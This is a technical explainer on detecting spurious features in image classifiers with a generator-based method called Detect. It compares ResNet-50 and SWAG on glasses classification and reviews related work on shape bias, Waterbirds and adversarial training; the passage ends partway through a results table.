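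Detect's judge has an easier task because it is given both versions of the picture, whereas the models in that experiment were given each picture alone. People also often go without glasses, so a bare face is not unusual in the way a bicycle without a handlebar is. If the judge does miss that the glasses are gone, however, it will label them unchanged, and Detect will wrongly count a task-relevant channel as spurious.

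Studies of other picture edits suggest how often such judges differ from people. In *VETO* (2026), a paper on protecting pictures from AI editing, five people and two models judged whether edits had succeeded. A Qwen model agreed with the human majority on 72% of the pictures and a Gemini model on 87%. Pairs of people agreed 82% of the time on average. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash matched the majority of five people in roughly 80% of cases and often rejected edits over subtle changes that people accepted. A judge with that tendency could make the opposite mistake in Detect, such as treating a new reflection on the lenses as a change to the glasses.

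The majority vote helps if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge is right 80% of the time, the majority over five faces would then be right 94% of the time. The vote does not help if a channel produces the same misleading change on every face, or if the channel was influential on only one face, because there is then only one judgment.

### Climbing to the boundary

Detect edits the task-relevant channels a second time. If editing a channel changes the classifier's answer, Detect uses a hill-climbing search (which makes small adjustments and keeps those that help) to look for the smallest edit to that channel that still changes the answer.

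For example, a channel might remove the glasses frames from a face. With a step of −10, the logit is −1.5, so the classifier outputs "no glasses". The logit is 0.4 at −6 and −0.1 at −7, so the boundary lies between those steps, and the search ends with a picture from that range. "No glasses" is a mistake if a thin frame is still clearly visible in that picture, but correct if the frame has gone.

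The vision-language model also makes this judgement, labelling each boundary test "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". Its instructions reserve "ambiguous" for poor or unclear pictures. This option is important because people often could not recognise the original class in Mimicry's boundary tests. Pictures from the spurious channels keep their original labels without another check, on the assumption that the edit did not change the glasses. Detect can then use both sets of pictures to retrain the classifier.

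### Faster than Mimicry, but not always closer

Chen and colleagues compared Detect with Mimicry on 50 starting pictures per task. The tasks were detecting glasses, classifying gender, telling 78 dog breeds apart and detecting cars. They also tested a simplified version of Detect that skips the relevance judgement and looks for the boundary along every sensitive channel.

The dog and car tests used only the simplified version. Judging which features are relevant to a dog's breed takes expert knowledge. For cars, Chen and colleagues reasoned that the generator produces only images of cars, so every feature it can change is irrelevant to whether a car is present. This holds only if each edited picture still shows a recognisable car.

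In the table, similarity compares the picture's structure before and after the edit, and identical pictures score 1. A smaller distance means the test came closer to the classifier's boundary.

| Task | Tool | Time | Similarity | Distance from boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Detect | 1.3 s | 0.730 | 0.035 |
| | Simplified Detect | 1.3 s | 0.731 | 0.060 |
| | Mimicry | 96.8 s | 0.420 | 2.996 |
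| Gender | Detect | 1.3 s | 0.668 | 2.442 |
| | Simplified Detect | 3.8 s | 0.714 | 0.566 |
| | Mimicry | 96.3 s | 0.415 | 1.867 |
| Cars | Simplified Detect | 3.2 s | 0.759 | 0.644 |
| | Mimicry | 51.0 s | 0.332 | 0.259 |
| Dogs | Simplified Detect | 3.7 s | 0.819 | 0.457 |
| | Mimicry | 12.3 s | 0.157 | 0.422 |

Detect was faster and changed the pictures less on every task. The smaller changes are expected because Detect edits a single channel, but they still make it easier for a tester to see what made the classifier change its answer.

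The speed comparison favours Detect because Detect used gradients from inside the classifier, while Mimicry needs only output probabilities. Ranking the channels by finite differences, which needs no gradients, took 139.5 seconds in the earlier test, longer than a whole Mimicry run on faces. The 1.3-second figure may also leave out part of the running time, since it cannot cover the same work as the SmoothGrad test, which took 5.8 seconds.

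On glasses, Detect appears to get much closer to the decision boundary than Mimicry, with a distance of 0.035 against 2.996. Weißl and colleagues originally measured Mimicry's boundary distance in class probabilities, and on that scale it cannot exceed about 1.2. The 2.996 must be on another scale, probably logits. At a logit of 3, the classifier still gives one class a 95% probability, while a logit of 0.035 is almost an even split.

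Mimicry should have been able to get closer to a logit of zero than its average distance of 3. Its search can move in a straight line from one face to another. If the first face has glasses, the second has none and the classifier gets both right, the logit must pass through zero somewhere between them, because it changes continuously. The remaining distance suggests that Mimicry often lacked a suitable second face to blend in. Weißl and colleagues designed it for generators that accept a class label, which lets it obtain a picture of the other class, but the official face generator doesn't accept class labels. The glasses result may therefore show mainly that Mimicry was a poor fit for this generator.

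Mimicry came clearly closer to the boundary on cars, but the difference on dogs was not significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that the car detector is robust, so shifting its output requires coarse changes to the picture, which adjusting a single channel seldom produces.

On gender, the full version of Detect did worse than Mimicry and much worse than its own simplified version, which differs only in that it doesn't restrict its search to channels judged task-relevant. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to the task, since glasses occupy one part of a face while perceived gender depends on many features together. If that is right, changing one relevant channel can remove a pair of glasses but often cannot move a face across the gender boundary. The simplified version could try more channels, and some of those outside the relevant group evidently moved faces closer to it.

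### More faces, more spurious features

A single pair of pictures is enough for a feature to count as spurious, so the number of spurious features found in the same classifier rises with the number of faces tested. Suppose an irrelevant feature lowers the logit by more than 40% on one face in a hundred. The chance of finding it in n faces is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 39% for 50 faces and 99% for 500.

Chen and colleagues reduce this effect in their counts by leaving out channels that were influential on only one face. The share of faces on which each feature matters would be more informative, because it does not grow with the number of faces and would distinguish a rare reaction from a constant one.

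The definition of relevance has a similar problem, which the majority vote hides. Under the definition, a feature is task-relevant if even one pair has different correct labels. But if a channel alters the eyebrows on ten faces and also erases a thin glasses frame on two of them, the vote is eight to two that the glasses have stayed the same. Detect therefore classifies the channel as spurious, even though it is relevant under the definition.

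Counting channels can also overstate the number of features a classifier relies on. If four channels all change the eyebrows, a classifier's reliance on eyebrows is counted as four features instead of one.

### Channels that change two things

The definitions assume that the two pictures in a pair differ in only one feature, but some channels change two attributes together, even in StyleSpace, which has a disentanglement score of 0.75. Detect handles these channels crudely. It uses the vision-language model only to check whether the glasses changed, so a channel that changes the glasses and something else counts as task-relevant.

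This can hide the kind of fault that the test should find. For example, classifier B relies on apparent age. If lowering one channel both removes the frames and smooths the wrinkles, the face looks younger and B's logit falls by more than 40%. The judge reports that the glasses have disappeared, and Detect counts the channel as evidence that B relies on a task-relevant feature. The result is the same as for classifier A, which does rely on the frames.

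Asking the model to list every visible change would allow a third category for mixed channels. This would also be harder to do well, since even the narrower question about glasses produced less agreement with people than simply labelling faces did.

### Who decides what is relevant?

People can mostly agree on which features a glasses classifier should use, but this is harder for gender. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) reports that the "Male" label in CelebA has a correlation of −0.79 with lipstick and −0.67 with heavy makeup. A correlation of −1 would mean that every picture has exactly one of the two labels. A gender classifier trained on these pictures is therefore likely to use lipstick. *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) describes a gender classifier that does so as biased and calls lipstick a shortcut.

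A feature is relevant if changing it can change the correct label, so whether lipstick is relevant to gender depends on what the label stands for. If the label stands for a real person's gender, lipstick is irrelevant, because putting it on does not change that gender. But a generated face belongs to nobody, so its label can only stand for the gender that people perceive, which lipstick can affect. A vision-language model that judges such edits has to apply one of these readings. The reading it applies determines whether the classifier seems to rely on sensible or spurious features, and which channels the full version of Detect may use to reach the gender boundary.

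Researchers do not share one standard for calling a correlation spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined how 287 papers justify the label. The most common reason, given in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation fails to hold on new data. Papers also cited relevance (36%), harm (28%) and what a person would use for the same task (18%), and some gave several reasons. Only 4% used a causal definition. Bell and Wang conclude that relevance comes from how researchers interpret the task and is not a property of the data.

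Relying on lipstick would meet some of these standards but might not meet others. People use lipstick to guess a stranger's gender, so a classifier that does the same is humanlike. But the link between lipstick and gender may be weaker outside celebrity photographs, and relying on it could harm people who do not fit the pattern.

Testers can decide which features should matter before they see any results. In the method from *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), the user first writes down a requirement, for example that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is less than ten metres ahead in the same lane. The user then supplies a tree of features that should make no difference, such as the other vehicle's type and colour and the background. A diffusion model changes these features in real photographs, and a vision-language model searches the failures for common features.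 In one test, changing the vehicle in front to a truck caused the most failures. Certain colours also caused failures consistently, including teal, which was not in the user's tree.

Mozumder and colleagues define robustness as meeting the requirement for all inputs and all irrelevant features, so one failing picture is enough to disprove it, just as one pair is enough to make a feature spurious in Detect. Unlike in Detect, other people can read the list of irrelevant features and object to it before the test starts. The vision-language model can add to that list, but it isn't used to determine from the edited pictures what the task is about. The method still assumes that each edit leaves the requirement's conditions intact. If the diffusion model also moved the truck into the next lane, accelerating would be correct, but the test would count it as a failure.

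## Two classifiers with 99% accuracy and different features

Chen and colleagues used Detect to compare two networks that classify CelebA photos by whether the person wears glasses. One labels 99.70% of the test photos correctly and the other 99.17%. But most of the influential edits they analysed for the more accurate network changed the glasses themselves, compared with only about a third for the other network.

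The more accurate network is a ResNet-50 pretrained on other pictures. Chen and colleagues then adjusted all of its weights on CelebA (full fine-tuning). The other is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Its body comes from SWAG, a family of networks that Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) trained on pictures and their hashtags in *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*. Chen and colleagues froze this body and trained only a small two-layer head on CelebA. They chose SWAG because it reportedly resists spurious features.

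ResNet is slightly more accurate than SWAG. In 1,000 photos, it would make 3 mistakes and SWAG about 8. On CelebA's gender label, SWAG is more accurate, with 98.91% compared to 98.17% for ResNet.

### The results on 88 faces

Chen and colleagues ran Detect on faces from 88 random seeds, again using a 40% fall in the logit as the threshold. In the table, an "edit" is one channel changed on one face, so a single face can have several edits.

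| | ResNet-50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| All influential edits | 548 | 524 |
| Edits kept (channel influential on more than one face) | 415 | 168 |
| Relevant edits | 329 | 55 |
| Spurious edits | 86 | 113 |
| All influential channels | 236 | 450 |
| Channels kept | 94 | 60 |
| Relevant channels | 68 | 39 |
| Spurious channels | 36 | 56 |
| Relevance ratio | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The relevance ratio is the share of influential channels that are task-relevant, so ResNet's is 68/(68 + 36) = 0.65 and SWAG's is 39/(39 + 56) = 0.41. Chen and colleagues conclude that ResNet relies more on task-relevant features. They suggest that SWAG's frozen body may have kept it from adapting to glasses, leaving it more dependent on incidental cues.

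Both networks had about six influential edits per face, so SWAG was not more sensitive overall. But its influential edits were spread over nearly twice as many channels.

### Frame style, face width and lighting

ResNet's most common spurious features included clothing and details on or near the glasses, such as frame style and eyebrow height. SWAG responded more to properties of the whole picture, and its most common spurious features included the width and contour of the face, lighting strength and exposure.

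Frame style is an odd entry on the list. It is spurious by definition, because replacing thick black frames with thin ones doesn't change the label "glasses". But even classifier A, which uses only the frames, could reasonably be less confident about a thin pair. Leaving frame style out would raise ResNet's ratio.

Chen and colleagues also tested the car detector YOLOv8 on 50 generated cars. It responded to colour saturation, a bronze tint and contrast, among other things. They counted every feature as irrelevant to whether a car is present, so there is no relevance ratio to compare. That may be too strict, because an edit could lower the "car" score by making an ambiguous vehicle look more like a truck. On a set of real car photos, YOLOv8 scored 97.63% if "truck" also counted as correct, but 78.83% if it didn't.

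For glasses, the relevant channels lay mostly in the generator's coarse layers, from 4×4 to 16×16, which control shape. Spurious channels appeared more often in the middle and late layers, especially from 512×512 upwards, which affect texture and lighting. For cars, they were spread more evenly. The paper is inconsistent here, since it also describes the spurious features for glasses as confined to coarse layers. SWAG's sensitivity to face width suggests that at least some of these features were in coarse layers.

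### Why clusters of heat maps could not settle it

As a comparison, Chen and colleagues ran an older method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed it so that people would not have to inspect thousands of heat maps one by one. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for each picture by dividing the classifier's score among the pixels, so that the shares add up to the score.
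2. Shrink the maps and measure how similar they are to one another.
3. Group similar maps into clusters. A gap in the eigenvalues of the similarity graph suggests how many clusters to use.
4. Look at pictures from each cluster to work out what the classifier responded to.

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a pair of classifiers much like ResNet and SWAG. Both recognised horses with high accuracy, but one relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photos. SpRAy sorted that classifier's heat maps into four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide ones. Editing the photos confirmed that it relied on the tag. Removing the tag lowered its "horse" score and barely affected the other classifier's, and pasting a tag onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the tag-reliant classifier's prediction from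 "car" to "horse".

The tag was easy to find because it sat far from the horse. On the glasses task, the eigenvalues suggested nine clusters, but a two-dimensional plot showed mostly one continuous cloud. The heat maps repeatedly marked the area around the glasses. A good glasses classifier should use that area, but so would one that relies on frame style or eyebrow height. Heat maps also can't isolate the effect of lighting, because it has no specific location in the image.

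SpRAy also needs the classifier to behave differently on some pictures than on others. If a classifier reacts to lighting on every face, its heat maps may never form a separate cluster. Delzer and Bender found SpRAy reliable only for simple, clearly separable features. When they used photos in which gender largely predicted blond hair, SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour instead of gender.

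The result on glasses is only a partial test of SpRAy. Chen and colleagues had no official code, so they wrote their own version, and they treated SpRAy as a pixel-level method. Delzer and Bender note that maps from a classifier's deeper layers can sometimes separate features that overlap in the image.

### Checking the relevance ratio

The ratio gives a channel that mattered on two faces the same weight as one that mattered on forty. Counting edits instead gives 329/415 = 0.79 for ResNet and 55/168 = 0.33 for SWAG, which widens the gap between the classifiers from 0.24 to 0.46. ResNet's relevant channels mattered on more faces than its spurious ones, with an average of 4.8 edits per channel compared with 2.4.

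Chen and colleagues kept 94 channels for ResNet, but its relevant and spurious channels add up to 104. They kept 60 for SWAG, but its relevant and spurious channels add up to 95. They explain that they dropped channels used on a single face, but not why the sums are too large.

Probably 10 of ResNet's channels and 35 of SWAG's are on both lists, because the vision-language model detected a change in the glasses on some faces and not on others. The totals fit this explanation if they also count such channels twice. Subtracting 95 from SWAG's 450 leaves 355 channels that mattered once, which is close to the 524 − 168 = 356 edits that the table leaves out. For ResNet, the two figures are 132 and 133. A misprint of the 60 would not explain the discrepancy, because 95 different channels that each mattered on at least two faces would give at least 190 edits, and the table has 168.

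This would conflict with the majority vote that Chen and colleagues describe, which should give each channel one label. It would also make SWAG's ratio very uncertain, because only 4 of its 60 channels would be purely relevant and 21 purely spurious, with the other 35 mixed.

| How to count mixed channels | ResNet-50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| As relevant | 68/94 = 0.72 | 39/60 = 0.65 |
| As spurious | 58/94 = 0.62 | 4/60 = 0.07 |

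ResNet stays ahead under either rule, but the gap could be 0.07 or 0.55. Counting by edits avoids this problem because each edit appears only once.

Both counts leave out channels that mattered on only one face, which removed 24% of ResNet's influential edits and 68% of SWAG's. With those edits included, SWAG's share of relevant edits would be 10% if all the dropped edits were spurious and 78% if all were relevant. ResNet's share would be between 60% and 84%. The extremes are unlikely, but the ranges overlap, so the table can't show which network had the higher share across all its influential edits.

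### How the settings could move the ratio

The 40% threshold affects relevant and spurious features differently if one kind usually has stronger effects. Suppose edits to three relevant channels lower a classifier's logit by 80%, 70% and 60%, and edits to three spurious ones lower it by 45%, 42% and 30%. The relevance ratio is 3/6 = 0.50 at a threshold of 25%, 3/5 = 0.60 at 40% and 3/3 = 1 at 50%. Chen and colleagues chose 40% to catch substantial changes without reacting to minor ones, and they acknowledge that the choice might affect the results. They report the ratio only at 40%, so whether ResNet would stay ahead at other thresholds is unknown.

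Whether a feature passes the threshold also depends on the starting logit. A face that starts at 0.5 needs a fall of just over 0.2, while one that starts at 10 needs a fall of more than 4. If a network is unsure about many of the generated faces, weak features will pass the threshold more easily.

Testing ResNet and SWAG with the same generator makes the comparison fairer, but the ratio still depends on how that generator divides a face into channels. If another generator used two channels for each of SWAG's 56 spurious ones, SWAG's ratio would fall from 0.41 to 39/(39 + 112) = 0.26 without any change in the classifier. ResNet's ratio would stay at 0.65 if the new generator didn't split the features ResNet uses. Grouping channels that change the same visible attribute would reduce this problem.

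The choice of faces could also matter. In the comparison with Mimicry, Chen and colleagues used truncation (ψ = 0.7), which pulls each face towards the average. If they did the same here, truncation probably reduced the number of the 88 faces that wore glasses, since most people in the training photos do not. Detect would then have to add glasses more often than remove them, and one may be easier than the other, as it was with the leaves in BigGAN's pictures of oranges and lemons.

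Truncation alone can also change a classifier's answer, as Merabishvili and colleagues found with other kinds of pictures. A different ψ would therefore change the starting logit of some faces, and so their threshold. Repeating the test at several values of ψ, with equal numbers of faces with and without glasses, would show how much the choice of ψ affects the results.

### Three differences at once

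The results show that two networks with similar accuracy responded differently to edits made with the same generator, but they don't explain why. ResNet is a convolutional network, which builds up its features from small neighbouring regions, while the SWAG model used here is a transformer. The two also differ in their pretraining and in how much of the network Chen and colleagues trained on CelebA. Any of these differences, or a combination, could have produced the different responses.

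Other experiments suggest that each difference can matter, although they measured accuracy instead of feature reliance. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) compared architectures by training classifiers to recognise grey hair on CelebA photos where 3,208 of the 4,010 grey-haired people were men. On the group each network handled worst, a transformer scored 4.3 percentage points higher than a convolutional network more than twice its size. One would expect the opposite if transformers were generally more prone to spurious features.

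The closest evidence on pretraining and freezing comes from Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*. They froze a range of networks and trained only a linear layer on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. With the same convolutional architecture, RegNetY-16GF, worst-group accuracy was 81% with SWAG pretraining and 65% with ImageNet pretraining.

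Mehta and colleagues also list results for a ResNet-50 that other researchers had fully fine-tuned. Both versions started from ImageNet pretraining.

| ResNet-50 on Waterbirds | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen body | 85.1% | 69.7% |
| Fully fine-tuned | 97.3% | 72.6% |

Fine-tuning raised overall accuracy by 12 points but worst-group accuracy by only 3. The frozen network was worse on every measure in the table, but its accuracy varied less between groups. This only partly supports the idea that freezing the body makes a network rely more on incidental cues, and the two results come from different experiments.

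The difference could also be due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can change how a network behaves. Chen and colleagues compared one ResNet with one SWAG network, so their results cannot show how much the ratio varies between copies of the same network trained with different seeds.

Testing more faces would not solve this. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) write the uncertainty in a comparison between two segmentation networks as

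SE² + δ_A² + δ_B²,

where SE is the uncertainty from the limited test set, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between training runs of the two methods. A larger test set reduces only SE. In their simulations of medical imaging, they set δ to one percentage point and found that a one-point advantage was very likely to be a false claim, however large the test set was.

The same reasoning applies to the relevance ratio. Suppose each network's ratio had a standard deviation of 0.10 between training runs. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.14, even if each ratio were measured on unlimited faces. If both training methods had the same average ratio and the variation were normal, two single runs would still differ by at least 0.24 about 9% of the time. With five runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference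 between the averages would fall to 0.06, and a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The most direct test of Chen and colleagues' explanation would compare copies of one pretrained network. Half would keep a frozen body and half would be fully fine-tuned on CelebA, with the same type of head and several random seeds for each half. Detect would apply the same edits to the same faces for every copy. If freezing the body causes the reliance on lighting and face shape, the frozen copies should have clearly lower relevance ratios than the fine-tuned ones. If copies within each half differ as much as the two halves do, the original gap may have come from chance variation in training.

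A larger version could test all three differences by combining two architectures (convolutional and transformer), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet and hashtags) and two ways of training on CelebA (frozen and full). Five runs of each of the eight combinations would require 40 networks. Mehta and colleagues used public weights for RegNetY networks and vision transformers, each with both kinds of pretraining, so the experiment could skip pretraining, the step that takes the most compute.

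All eight combinations are necessary because the causes may interact. Freezing might do little harm to a network that learned from hashtags but a lot to one that learned from ImageNet, and testing freezing on only one of them would not reveal this.

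## Whether feature reliance predicts robustness

On the glasses task, SWAG had a relevance ratio of 0.41, lower than ResNet's 0.65. If a lower ratio makes a network less robust, SWAG should lose more accuracy than ResNet on photographs that differ from the training data. Chen and colleagues did not compare the two networks on such photographs. The best-known attempt to link feature reliance to robustness concerns texture and shape.

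### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks recognise objects by texture or by shape. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 gave a photo of a cat a 71% probability of "tabby cat", but when the cat was repainted with elephant skin, it gave a 64% probability of "Indian elephant".

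The full test used 1,280 of these cue-conflict pictures and 16 classes. Human participants saw each picture for a fraction of a second, then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score, called shape bias, is

(answers that match the shape) / (answers that match the shape or the texture).

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the picture's shape or its texture. If a network answers by shape on 200 pictures, by texture on 600 and with some other class on 480, its shape bias is 200/800, or 25%. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, ResNet-50 had 22.1%, and three older networks had between 17.2% and 42.9%.

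Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photo in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It was more accurate than a standard ResNet-50 under almost every distortion tested, such as noise and changes in contrast, but less accurate on blurred images. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on ordinary and repainted photos together avoided most of this loss, giving 74.6% accuracy. It also lowered the error score on ImageNet-C, a set of photos with added noise, fog and other corruptions, from the standard network's 76.7 to 69.3.

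They attributed the robustness to the network's reliance on shape, since noise, rain and snow disturb textures more than outlines. But the repainted photos also gave the network much more varied pictures to learn from, and that variety alone could have made it more robust.

### 48 networks with the same architecture

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested whether feature reliance predicts robustness in 48 ResNet-50 networks. All were trained on ImageNet without outside data and differed only in the training method. They tested the networks on ordinary photos, corrupted or unusually hard photos, renditions such as sketches and paintings, and images with adversarial pixel changes.

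Shape bias did not explain robustness in general. The only consistent pattern across all 48 networks was that those with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary photos. Among the networks without adversarial training, those with more shape bias were somewhat better at recognizing renditions, which makes sense because a drawing of a dog keeps the dog's shape but loses the texture of its fur. The adversarially trained networks did best on renditions and pixel attacks when their shape bias was around 50%. Gavrikov and Keuper also cite an earlier experiment in which a different way of altering the training pictures increased shape bias without improving robustness to corruptions.

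Gavrikov and Keuper found that robustness was more closely linked to the use of very fine detail, which people can hardly use. When they filtered out everything else, the pictures looked mostly like noise. Networks that could still classify some of them tended to do better on every kind of test except pixel attacks, although the benefit levelled off. Even the best network recognised only 9% of the filtered pictures on average. Gavrikov and Keuper caution that the networks may have used shortcuts that several of the test sets share.

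Ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted results on the other tests fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.79 when pixel attacks and a set of repainted photos are excluded. This does little to help choose between ResNet and SWAG, whose accuracies on glasses differ by only half a percentage point.

### Removing one kind of feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding itself. They identify three flaws in the cue-conflict test:

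- The borrowed texture also brings colours and pieces of outline with it.
- It covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does.
- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

They also argue that a network can favour one feature when two conflict, yet not need that feature to classify images correctly. Suppose a network gives a class 3 points for matching texture and 2 for matching shape. A cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so the network always answers by texture and has a shape bias of zero. If a filter removes the texture from an ordinary photo of a cat, "cat" still has 2 points and every other class has none, so the network loses no accuracy.

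A test like Detect would give a third result by counting texture as influential, because removing the texture lowers the score for "cat" from 5 to 2, a 60% fall that exceeds the 40% threshold.

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy remained after they weakened one kind of feature. They smoothed away texture, removed colour, or cut each picture into square tiles and shuffled them. A 3×3 grid disrupts the overall shape, while a 6×6 grid also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 pictures. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

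| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 depend mainly on local shape. But the columns are hard to compare because the filters differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, smoothing with nearly the same settings left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have hurt performance more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the tiles.

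Comparisons within a column are safer because every network was given the same pictures. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, yet one kept 28% of its accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle and the other kept 62%. Differences in training can therefore change feature reliance a great deal, which is another reason not to attribute the gap between ResNet and SWAG to architecture. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity, because some training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble the shuffle.

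Reliance also varied with the task. ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Relying on texture is not necessarily a fault, since a field or residential area may have no distinctive outline.

### SWAG's results on bird photographs

Chen and colleagues cited the Waterbirds experiments by Mehta and colleagues as evidence that SWAG resists spurious features. In 95% of the Waterbirds training pictures, the background matches the type of bird. The rarest of the four combinations of bird and background appears in 56 of the 4,795 pictures. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations.

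For frozen vision transformers of three sizes, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Transformer | ImageNet pretraining | SWAG pretraining | SWAG, then fine-tuning on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
| ViT-H/14 | not tested | 82.1% | 90.1% |

SWAG pretraining raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 12 points for the two network sizes that had a comparison. These networks still misclassified 18% to 25% of the worst group, and the 90.1% result required a very large network and further training on ImageNet. Mehta and colleagues also used worst-group accuracy to choose the training settings, which requires knowing the background of each validation picture.

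These results are compatible with SWAG's low relevance ratio because a network can largely ignore scenery and still respond to lighting. Waterbirds varies the scenery behind a bird, while Detect varied features such as the lighting and the width of a face.

Worst-group accuracy counts wrong answers, whereas Detect counts any fall in the logit of more than 40%, even if the answer stays the same. The answer changes only when the logit falls by more than 100%.

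The number of errors a spurious feature causes also depends on how often it varies in real photos. Suppose that unusually dark lighting lowers a glasses classifier's logit by 3, and that 5% of photos start with a logit low enough for this to change the answer. If 2% of photos are that dark and darkness is unrelated to the starting logit, lighting causes errors in 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 of photos, or one per 1,000. SWAG makes about eight errors per 1,000 in total, so the effect would be easy to miss. In a new collection where 20% of photos are that dark, lighting would cause ten errors per 1,000.

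A direct check would be to sort real photos by lighting and face width and compare the error rates of ResNet and SWAG in each group. Li and colleagues did something similar for pedestrians and crosswalks, and in that case the weakness found with generated pictures also appeared on photographs.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) looks for spurious features without editing pictures. It compares a classifier's learned weights for each class with vectors that represent words, and discards words related to any of the classes. The features it found also affected other networks, and in the worst case reduced accuracy on an ImageNet class by 95%. The classifiers still relied on these features after full fine-tuning. Fully fine-tuning SWAG might therefore not remove its reliance on lighting and face shape, although Chen and colleagues' explanation suggests it would.

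### When relying on context helps

*HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) points out that many ImageNet photos of butterflies also contain flowers. The flowers are evidence that an insect is a butterfly, even though they don't make it one. If the insect is blurred, a classifier that also uses the flowers will be right more often, as long as new photos follow the same pattern.

The results Mehta and colleagues list for two fully trained ResNet-50s show how much context can help. One model was trained in the ordinary way and the other with GroupDRO, which reduces the error on the worst-performing group and needs a background label for every training image.

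| Training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| GroupDRO | 91.8% | 89.2% |

The overall figures cannot be plain averages over the 5,794 test pictures. An accuracy of 97.3% would mean 156 errors in total, but a 27.4% error rate in even the smallest group, which has 642 pictures, would mean 176. The figures are probably averages weighted by each group's share of the training pictures, where 95% of the backgrounds match. If so, the 97.3% is a poor comparison for the frozen ResNet-50's 85.1%, which seems to be a plain average.

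With that weighting, it is possible to estimate when context stops being useful. Assume that each network's accuracy on all mismatched pictures equals its worst-group accuracy. Ordinary training then gets 98.6% of the matched pictures right, since 0.95 × 98.6 + 0.05 × 72.6 = 97.3, and GroupDRO gets 91.9%. If a share q of new pictures is mismatched, the two networks are equally accurate when

98.6(1 − q) + 72.6q = 91.9(1 − q) + 89.2q,

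which gives q ≈ 0.29. The network that uses the background is more accurate until about 29% of the pictures break the pattern.

The argument against relying on context is that its correlation with the object may change after training, often without anyone noticing. Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors fall. A pedestrian detector that relies on crosswalks may do well on average, but its errors will mostly involve people crossing elsewhere, where drivers are least likely to expect them.

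Better networks may not have to give up much accuracy to avoid relying on spurious features. Yazdan Parast and colleagues note that an ordinarily trained network often represents both the bird and the background, and that the problem may be how its last layer weights them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* found that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from methods designed to reduce spurious reliance, and that architecture and pretraining mattered greatly. The paper's best worst-group accuracies were 97% on Waterbirds and 92% for hair colour in CelebA, but only 50% on FMoW, a satellite image dataset.

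### Training on edited faces

If reliance on irrelevant features causes errors on real photos, training a classifier to ignore those features should reduce the errors. In 2020, Gowal, Qin and colleagues tested this with StyleGAN in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*. They found latent values that reproduced each training photo and divided these values into a coarse part c and a fine part v. The fine part covered the layers from 128×128 upwards, which mainly control the colour scheme. They assumed that changing v would never change the label.

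For each photo, they searched for fine values v′ that made the classifier err, then trained it to give the original label y anyway. Training therefore reduces the average, over all photos, of

max over v′ of Loss(F(G(c, v′)), y).

For comparison, the researchers also trained classifiers with randomly chosen fine values and with adversarial pixel changes. The table shows accuracy on real CelebA test photos for four attributes. They named only one attribute, smiling, and withheld the names of the other three as sensitive.

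| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.49% | 90.22% | 83.52% | 78.05% |
| Adversarial pixel changes (smaller of two sizes) | 95.34% | 91.11% | 81.43% | 76.61% |
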